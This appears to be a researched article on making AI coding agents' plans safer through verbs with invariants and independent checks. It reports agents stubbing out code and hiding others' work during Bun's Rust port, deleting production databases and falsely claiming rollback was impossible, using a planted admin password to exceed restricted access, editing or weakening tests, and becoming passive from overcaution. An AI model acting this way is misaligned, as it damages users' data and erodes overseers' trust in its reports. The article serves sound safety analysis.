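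The port relied on Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and runs against the finished program, so the same tests work for the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, with about 1.4 million individual comparisons.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to expressing Zig patterns in Rust. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers caught serious mistakes that compiled without errors, including one that released the same memory twice.

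The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he says the problem stopped within hours. Some instances also ran commands that discarded or hid the unfinished work of others in the same folder, until he banned those commands.

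Claude then worked through the test suite, starting with 972 failing test files out of roughly 4,170, and two days later 23 were left. One failing test fed Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file without one. This changed observable behaviour, though few users would object.

Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He says the agents didn't delete or skip any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running.

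By 8 July, people had found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different:

- Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" statement. The Rust equivalent that Claude chose disappears from the version that users install. One such statement also updated a list of files, so the update stopped happening and live reloading broke for some projects. The developers' own test build still worked.
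- The old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain texts, whereas the new one crashed.
- Claude had set a size limit to a temporary value of 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that promised to correct it later. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.
- A function that colours text misread the colour marker after a package's name and printed part of the marker as text, so "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

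Searching the new code for comments about temporary values could have caught the third mistake before the merge. Differential fuzzing of the old and new versions would have had a good chance of catching the second. Since the merge, the team has run fuzzers on Bun's parsers more than 100 billion times, which has led to about 15 fixes. Sumner doesn't mention comparing the two versions' outputs, so this fuzzing may find crashes more reliably than silent changes in results.

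Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is about one per 28,000 lines, but that includes only the regressions people had noticed in under two months, when the port was available as a preview and inside a few products, including Claude Code. The rate is also a poor guide to what an ordinary team could expect, because few projects have 1.4 million comparisons to test against, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

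### Three databases that agents emptied

Besides PocketOS, in the three best-known cases of agents deleting databases, the agent deleted data that nobody had asked it to touch. Reports usually call such cases migration failures, but in these three the agents didn't convert any data incorrectly.

| | SaaStr, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Personal project on Supabase, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
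| Task | Build an application, with a freeze on changes in force | Move the site's infrastructure | Repair the database's schema |
| Command | Not named in the summaries | `terraform destroy` | `prisma migrate diff` |
| What the agent deleted | The production database | The production database and its automatic snapshots | All 22 tables |
| Broken invariant | Nothing changes during a freeze | Production data survives the move | Comparing schemas leaves the data alone |
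| Check that could have prevented it | Give the agent read-only access during the freeze | List what the command would delete | Confirm that the target is a disposable database |
| Recovered | The data, through Replit's rollback | The data, a day later, from a copy that AWS held | Most of the content, partly by rebuilding it |
| Main witness | The founder | The founder | An anonymous Reddit user |

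Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted the production database, although he had declared a freeze. *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents that exceed their instructions, reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback then restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

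Terraform is a tool that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks, and its state file lists what it manages. Its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. In the DataTalks.Club case, according to Kaya and colleagues, the agent ran "destroy" with an out-of-date state file and deleted the production database along with the rest. Terraform can print what it would delete without deleting anything, so someone could have searched that output for the production database.

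OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an AI-generated summary, identifies the agent as Claude Code and says that the founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost two and a half years of data. It doesn't mention that the data was recovered. As with PocketOS, the hosting company had a copy that the customer's tools couldn't reach, and the first reports of a permanent loss were wrong.

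The Supabase case shows most clearly how a verb in a plan can mislead. Supabase hosts databases, and Prisma is a tool that manages their schemas. Prisma's "migrate diff" command compares two schemas, which sounds harmless. To do this, Prisma may need a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and uses for a trial run. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent, running Claude Opus 5, gave Prisma the address of the production database as the shadow. Prisma then emptied it, as it would any shadow database. A reader who saw only "compare the schemas" in a plan would have had no reason to object.

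The agent could have caught this by counting the tables at the address before running the command, since a disposable database shouldn't contain 22 tables of real content. The details are somewhat uncertain because they come from one person's Reddit post, and the two articles also listed in the incident database appear to retell it.

A faulty migration and a correct command aimed at the wrong database need different checks. If a script shortens customers' names in the right database, somebody can compare the old column with the new one afterwards and repair the damage, as long as the old column still exists. At DataTalks.Club and in the Supabase project, the commands worked as designed. Comparing the data afterwards would only have confirmed that it was gone, so the useful check was to look at the target before running anything. SaaStr fits neither description as well, because all changes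 to production were forbidden during the freeze.

Faulty migrations may still be more common than emptied databases. An emptied database stops an application at once, and its owner has a reason to post about it. If a migration shortened twelve customers' names, they might not notice for years, and nobody would post about it.

### Why the incidents don't give a rate

Incident reports, however many, can't show how often agents lose data, because nobody counts the migrations that went well. A rise in reports could mean that agents are more likely to lose data, that more people use them, or that journalists cover more of the incidents.

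Rerunning an incident under controlled conditions helps show how often agents cause harm, though the samples so far are small. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt ten incidents in which agents had destroyed something, and ran two commercial agents on each without human approval: Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent made three attempts at both the Replit and Terraform cases. Neither caused harm, and in the Replit case both asked for permission first. Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of three attempts at the Replit case when the researchers ran it in their own simpler agent program.

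That is encouraging, but three attempts without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 63%. Across nine of the ten incidents, each agent made 27 attempts and did no harm. In the tenth, which involved placeholder files, both did harm every time. If a placeholder had the checksum that the user's check expected, neither agent detected a problem.

No published benchmark seems to measure how much data agents lose while migrating it. Kaya and colleagues come closest. They gave small AI models running on one laptop tasks in a simulated shop's database, then counted the protected rows that nobody could restore afterwards. With default settings, the agents permanently lost protected rows in 15% of attempts on the database system MySQL and 14% on PostgreSQL. They lost none on Cassandra, because it saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table.

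More than half of the losses affected only a backup copy of the orders table. In one task, agents had to tidy up the production database by removing everything except a list of tables that the application uses. The list didn't include the backup, and the agents deleted it in more than 80% of attempts on MySQL and PostgreSQL. Without the cases where only the backup was lost, the loss rates fall to 7% on MySQL and 5% on PostgreSQL.

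The headline figures come from tasks such as freeing disk space, summarising notes and raising prices, so they aren't migration rates. They leave out the one live schema change, which added a currency to every order. The models were also far weaker than those in Codex or Claude Code. The study's findings about the databases and about agents that run into a refusal are more useful.

One protection Kaya and colleagues tested was an account that can edit rows but can't delete tables or change the schema. It prevented much of the loss of backup copies, but an agent with such an account can't carry out a schema migration. The researchers also left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted accounts found it in 106 attempts and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a schema change that their own account didn't allow. PocketOS lost its database after an agent made a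 similar choice.

The agents' own reports were an unreliable record of the damage they caused. In at least a fifth of the attempts that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting.

Kaya and colleagues also used a script, with no AI model, to run typical mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Of 80 combinations of mistake and database, 68 permanently destroyed protected rows. None did when the researchers first set up the minimum backup recommended by each database's makers. The backup test was favourable because no data had changed between the backup and the mistake.

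The plan step "roll back if the migration fails" can restore a deleted table on some databases but not on others. In one of the scripted mistakes, the script opened a transaction (a group of changes that the database can undo together), deleted the orders table and then rolled back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB didn't, because they make earlier changes permanent before they delete a table and can't undo the deletion either.

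## Could AI plans favour such verbs and verify them?

An approver who reads "refactor the tax calculation" in a plan knows what should stay the same, but not who will check it or what the agent will do if the check fails. A plan format could require the agent to supply both. For every verb that carries an invariant, the agent would fill in six fields. The shop's step "refactor the tax calculation so that all tax rules are in one file" might look like this:

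| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | The tax functions in the billing module, and nothing outside that module |
| Invariant | Every amount on every invoice and refund, to the cent, and the order of the items |
| Observers | Customers, the refund function, the accountant's monthly export and the warehouse |
| Permitted exceptions | Log messages may use different words, and an invoice may take up to two seconds |
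| Checker | A script that the agent can't edit, which runs last year's orders and 30,000 generated ones through both versions |
| Action on failure | Restore the old code, report the first order that differs, and stop |

The goal stays in the step's title, because an agent could satisfy all six fields by changing nothing.

If the agent can't name a checker for a step, the format should also require it to write "change the tax calculation" instead of "refactor the tax calculation". The approver then knows that only a careful reading of the code protects the invoices. Without that rule, an agent told to prefer verbs like "refactor" could just relabel its vague steps.

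Some agents' plans already contain part of this information. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 85 saved plan files, found in ten of the 36,710 open-source projects searched. Refactoring and migration made up the largest group, with 20 plans. Sections on files and locations, which roughly match the object field, appeared in 46 plans, and sections on testing and validation in 40. None of the study's nine kinds of section matches the observers or the action on failure, though a plan may mention these elsewhere. One project supplied 66 of the 85 files, so the counts mostly describe one team's habits.

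One of the plans moves a WordPress project's automated tests to a new service. The agent must prove that the new service works before retiring the old one, as in a careful data migration.

### Contracts, planners and the frame problem

Attaching obligations to a piece of work is an old idea in programming. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) compares a call from one part of a program to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The client pays 100 francs and hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, and the courier must deliver it within four hours but owes nothing if the package is heavier.

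In software, the caller must meet a routine's precondition, and the routine must then meet its postcondition. Meyer uses these duties to assign fault. A false precondition means the caller has a bug, and a false postcondition means the called routine has one. The same rule works for a plan. If a migration starts without a restorable backup, somebody put the steps in the wrong order. If the backup existed and the migration still lost invoices, the migration itself is wrong.

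In Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, the keyword "old" gives a value from before the call. A postcondition can require that "count = old count + 1". An invariant is the special case in which the value does not change, as in "total = old total".

Meyer wanted exactly one party to be responsible for each condition, and he advised against checking a condition twice because redundant checks complicate programs. But he was describing contracts between "honest parties". *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies his idea to AI agents and assumes nothing about the agent, so it puts the whole contract into a postcondition and leaves the judging to a party that the agent can't reach.

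Planning programs took a similar approach two decades before Meyer's article. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at the Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS, a program that found sequences of actions for reaching a goal and described each action by its preconditions and effects. The action "migrate invoices" would have the precondition "a restorable backup exists" and the effect "the new database holds the invoices". The planner could then place "back up" before it, because only that action establishes the precondition.

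STRIPS also avoided the frame problem, the difficulty of writing down everything that an action leaves unchanged, by assuming that an action changes only what its listed effects specify. This assumption is safe inside the planner's model, where nothing else can happen, but not for a command on a real server, whose effects nobody has fully listed.

AI researchers have names for the two ways such lists fall short. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. At PocketOS, deleting the volume also deleted its backups, an effect that the agent's request didn't mention. The qualification problem concerns preconditions. John McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires the oars and rowlocks to be present, unbroken and compatible, and anyone can think of more requirements. Restoring a backup is similar, and a restore test is useful because it reveals unmet preconditions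 that nobody thought to list.

Models can mostly keep to a fixed list of actions. *LexiCon* (2025) asked models for plans in five simple worlds, such as stacking blocks, and counted the plans that a program couldn't translate directly into PDDL, a later planning language in the STRIPS tradition. At most 3% of the plans from OpenAI's o3 failed to translate in any world. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well in four worlds, but 70–81% of its plans failed in the fifth. Up to half of DeepSeek R1's plans for stacking blocks failed. A tool that accepts only listed verbs should therefore be practical, as long as it rejects malformed steps and asks for replacements.

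### Checking the plan or checking each action

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three strengths of constraint on a model. A prompt-only constraint exists only as an instruction. For a stronger kind, code checks for violations and rejects or repairs them. The strongest is capability-bound, meaning the model has no way to violate it. For example, the constraint "Don't delete the old table" could be a sentence in the plan, a script that inspects every command, or an account without permission to delete tables.

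Several recent systems attach constraints of the second strength to agents' tool calls. *ToolGate* (2026) represents each call as a Hoare triple and adds an invariant that must hold after every call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that bind the agent only under a stated assumption. For example, the agent must issue refunds within the authorised limit if a policy service supplies valid authorisation. Other systems check the plan instead. In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), a program called a model checker compares a language model's plan with the user's rules and reports violations to both the user and the language model.

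He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, checked both the plan and the actions, so their experiments show what each check contributes. The system works as follows:

1. People and a language model turn a company's written policy into formal rules. One rule is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after it has confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights.
2. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language.
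3. Dafny, an automatic verifier, tries to prove that every call in the plan meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a proof fails, the agent learns why and revises the plan, up to eight times.
4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the rules and blocks any that would break one. The agent then uses the plan to find another way forward.

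The researchers tried this with four models on 207 tasks. The table shows the results for the strongest of them, Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Airline service (50 tasks) | Online shop (114 tasks) | Files and documents (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with no checks | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed with no checks and no broken rule | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed with Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
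| Cost per task with no checks | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task with Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

No agent broke a rule under Soteria. Under rival systems, including two that also check rules or contracts while the agent runs, agents followed the rules in at most 93% of tasks. But He and colleagues scored the agents on the same rules that Soteria enforces, so the perfect score follows from the design. They also corrected and added rules while they audited the results. In the third column, the agent completed 13 tasks without checks but broke a rule in eight of them. With Soteria, it completed eight tasks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a broken rule does.

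The researchers also switched the parts on one at a time for the airline tasks. GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified plan, 12 with a library of ready-made sub-plans and none with the monitor. For Gemini 3 Flash, the counts in the same order were 27, 24, 22 and zero. A verified plan doesn't prevent much by itself, because the agent may depart from it. For the shop, this means somebody has to check what the agent did to the billing module, however good the plan was.

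None of these systems checks that a refactoring preserved behaviour. Their rules mostly govern which calls an agent may make, in what order and with what data. Such rules are well suited to enforcing "back up before you migrate", but checking that a refactored billing module still behaves as it did requires a tool that runs both versions.

Xu, Mitra and colleagues (*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025) came closer to checking each plan step. In their VeriMAP system, a strong model writes the plan and tests for each step, and a cheaper model carries out the steps. If a step's result fails any test, the cheaper model tries again, and after three failures the strong model writes a new plan. VeriMAP solved 40.5% of 74 hard programming tasks, about three tasks more than the strong model working alone, which solved 36.5%. The same two models with a plan but no checks solved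 28.4%.

On the programming tasks, VeriMAP's tests passed a faulty result in 23% of cases and rejected a correct one in 22%. When another model was given only a general instruction to verify the step, it passed a faulty result in 72% of cases. That version solved only 28% of the tasks, so it seems to have approved practically every wrong answer. On olympiad mathematics, VeriMAP's tests passed a faulty result in 55% of cases. A planner can write useful checks, but an approver shouldn't treat a check as reliable just because it came with the plan.

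### One instruction, four steps

Suppose the shop's owner tells an agent to "tidy billing and move invoices to the new database". "Tidy" carries no invariant, so it could cover changing where amounts are rounded. "Move" means that the invoices end up in exactly one place, so the agent will have to delete the old ones, and anyone who approves the sentence also approves that unstated deletion.

The agent could rewrite the instruction as four steps:

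| Step | What must stay the same | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the database and restore it to a scratch system | Recoverability | Compare counts, totals and checksums with those recorded when the backup began | Stop the whole plan |
| Refactor the billing module so that all tax rules are in one file | Every amount, and the order of the items | Run the existing tests, last year's orders and 30,000 generated orders through both versions | Restore the old code and report the order that differs |
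| Migrate the invoices to the new database | Every value in every invoice | Rebuild the old table from the new one and compare them in full, then compare invoices printed from each | Keep using the old table |
| Delete the old table | Nothing in the table | Before deleting, confirm that the full comparison passed, that no program still uses the table and that a final backup restores | Keep the table and ask |

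The refactoring and the migration are separate steps, as a refactoring and a bug fix should be, so that the cause of any difference can be traced. If the agent did both at once and invoice 4,017 came out a cent lower, the cause could be the new code or the new database. If the agent checks the invoices after the refactoring, while the old database is still in place, any difference comes from the code.

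If one of the first three steps goes wrong, the shop can discard the bad backup, restore the old code or go on using the old table. The owner could therefore approve those steps together and let the agent continue as long as the checks pass. Nobody can repair the deletion by comparing data afterwards, because one side of the comparison will be gone. The deletion needs separate human approval, which should be requested once the evidence exists, not a month earlier with the rest of the plan.

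The request should also give the table's full address and the number of rows the owner should expect to lose. In the Supabase incident, such a count would have shown that the agent had the wrong database. The final backup matters too, because the backup from the first step may be weeks old by now and lacks every invoice the shop has since written to the old table.

A monitor like Soteria's could enforce the order. Before allowing any call that deletes a table, it would check that an earlier call had compared that table with its replacement and found no unexplained difference, and that no call had written to the table since. Without the second check, a comparison made before the final week of orders would be enough to allow the deletion.

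### Work that is meant to change behaviour

Much useful programming changes what software does, and verbs that imply preserving something seem to offer little help with that work. Of the 85 plans that Abubakar and colleagues found, 65 were mainly for something other than refactoring or migration, such as adding features, writing tests or fixing bugs.

Even an intended change leaves most behaviour alone, so the plan can describe the change as a permitted exception. Suppose the shop decides to round tax on the order total. The step becomes "fix the rounding", and the exception is that the tax on each order may change from the sum of the rounded item taxes to the rounded total tax. For three items at €0.99, the tax should fall from €0.60 to €0.59. For two, it should stay at €0.40. The checker runs last year's orders through both versions and calculates the expected difference for each. If the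 tax on one of those two-item orders changes, the agent has broken something else.

New features often work the same way. If the agent adds gift vouchers, invoices for orders without a voucher shouldn't change. A complete redesign of the customer's account page keeps much less constant, so the agent should call it a change and ask somebody to review it.

### A reassuring word may lower scrutiny

Reviewers have limited time and may be tempted to check a step called "refactor" less closely. If the label is wrong, it may do more harm than "change", because reviewers would be more likely to question a step called "change". People and agents both mislabel their work often enough to make this a serious worry.

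A planning tool could reduce the risk by displaying "refactor (unchecked)" until an independent checker has run, then replacing it with what the checker found, such as "1,000,000 past orders compared, 0 differences". The reviewer would then rely on the comparison rather than the verb. A reviewer who sees "unchecked" should read the code as carefully as if the agent had written "rewrite".

Some faulty steps would still pass their checks. A check against last year's orders, for example, can't reveal a mistake that affects only a product the shop began selling this year. A team could have somebody read a random sample of the steps that passed to see whether the checkers miss anything important.

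### Agents that weaken their own checks

An agent that both chooses the verb and writes the check can make them match without doing the work properly. Researchers have shown that agents sometimes do this under pressure.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written task. They told the agents to follow the task, so any agent that passed the tests had broken its instructions. On tasks from real projects where the tests also contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 about half. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that satisfied the tests without doing what the task required. *EvilGenie* (2025), a similar benchmark, found such behaviour in all three commercial coding agents it tested, though less often in the newer of Anthropic's reasoning models.

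These tasks are set up as traps, and agents seem to do better in ordinary work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 agent-assisted pull requests with 95,759 that had no detectable agent involvement, from the same 391 Java projects. The agent-assisted requests were less likely to delete tests, with odds between 0.51 and 0.77 times as high, and less likely to modify them. When they did modify tests, they more often added checks. But the study includes only accepted requests, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst ones. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents working under a rules file removed 101 lines of checks from existing tests over 504 steps, though some of those removals may have been justified.

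Agents more commonly write weak tests than sabotage strong ones. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes agents made to test files. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained no check of a specific result, or only a weak one, such as whether a function returned anything. Newly created files give a fairer measure of test quality, since a change to an existing file may add lines to a test that already has good checks. Among new files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and Codex produced 65% of the pull requests.

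*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program, compared with 26% of other test commits. A test that replaces the tax function with a stand-in can't detect a change in the real function.

Another weakness is that agents often write tests after changing the code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) looked at 5,439 patches in which agents had edited tests. In 52.0%, the agent wrote all of its tests after the last code edit that the task needed, and it wrote any before in only 16.7%. A test that an agent writes after moving the rounding may well record €0.59 as the correct tax.

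Existing tests don't fully make up for this. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and Lam, 2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, no existing test ran any changed line, so passing those tests gives no evidence about the changes.

For verbs that carry an invariant, the old program is a better source of checks than the agent. Somebody can record the program's results before the agent edits anything and keep the recording where the agent can't change it. Before relying on the script that compares old and new results, the team should also test it on a planted mistake, such as a moved rounding step.

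The experiments by Zhong and colleagues support restricting access to the checks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on honest tasks. Making the tests read-only kept most of the benefit of seeing them, though agents could still cheat in other ways. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests. Another model that read the record of an agent's work caught only 42–65% of the cheating on tasks from real projects.

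When a check fails, "report and stop" is a better default than "try again until the check passes". Letting agents submit repeatedly, with feedback about the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Letting them stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

### Side effects that nobody named

The shop's billing module might send an email whenever it creates an invoice. If the checker runs a million past orders through both versions, it could send customers two million emails, even if every invoice matches and the refactoring has kept its invariant.

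Listing more observers helps, but the ramification problem means that the list will never be complete. The team can add a frame condition that doesn't depend on foresight by limiting what each step is able to touch. For the four-step plan, the limits could be:

- The refactoring runs on a machine with no access to the live database, customers or the payment provider, and the machine records any attempt to contact them.
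- The migration uses an account that can read the old table and write to the new one.
- The deletion uses an account that can delete only the old table, and the agent receives it after the human approval.

These are capability-bound constraints, so they hold even if the agent misreads the plan. They fail if the agent finds a password that grants more access, as happened at PocketOS and in Kaya and colleagues' laboratory experiments, so somebody has to search the agent's files for other credentials before the work starts.

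### The cost of checking

Some of these checks are quick. If the billing module handles 1,000 orders per second, running a million past orders through both versions, one after the other, takes about 33 minutes, and running 30,000 generated orders takes a minute. But a restore test can take many hours when the database is large and the disks are slow, and a person has to spend time writing a good generator of orders.

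Formal rules also take time to write and can make tasks more expensive. Writing and checking the rules for Soteria took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 rules. A company can reuse them for every task in the same field, but the agent still has to write and verify its plans. With Claude Opus 4.6, this made the airline tasks about 2.5 times as expensive as without checks, partly because the agent wrote a new plan whenever the customer replied. The file and document tasks needed one plan each and cost less than half as much as without checks, apparently because the agent wasted fewer steps.

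A team can match the check to the possible loss. For a variable renamed inside one function, compiling the code and running the existing tests is enough. A change to software that bills a million orders a year justifies an afternoon spent comparing results from before and after. If a team plans to delete its original invoices after backing them up, a test restore is worth the hours it takes.

### Has anybody tested the idea?

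Nobody seems to have published an experiment that limits the verbs in agents' plans and measures whether the agents then break fewer things. Thillen and colleagues found in their planning experiments that a plan alone doesn't make refactoring safer, but they left the choice of verbs to the agents. Abubakar and colleagues call it an open question whether plan files affect outcomes at all.

Experiments show that small changes in the wording of instructions can matter. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), each project's instruction file conflicted with its existing code. At first, only 7.5% of Claude Code's choices matched the code, but adding one sentence raised that share to 94.4%. With Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, the same sentence made the share jump from 0.8% to 88.3%. Without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs, and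 the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. With it, no run rewrote existing code.

Wording can also make agents too cautious. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. When the prompt explicitly told them to edit the code, the rates fell to 56.5% and 36.5%. Prompts that made the agents more cautious about working code also made them passive when the code was broken. An agent allowed to write only "refactor", "migrate" and "back up" might likewise avoid a bug fix the shop needs.

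Researchers could test this directly by giving the same jobs to three groups of agents. The first group would plan freely, the second would have to choose from a list of verbs, and the third would have to use the list and also attach a check that it can't edit. The researchers would compare the old and new programs with a fuzzer that none of the agents had seen. They would also count how many requested changes the agents completed, because an agent could avoid breaking anything by making no changes. If 26% of the free plans led to a change in behaviour, as in the short programs that Dristi and Dwyer studied, about 145 jobs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 13%.
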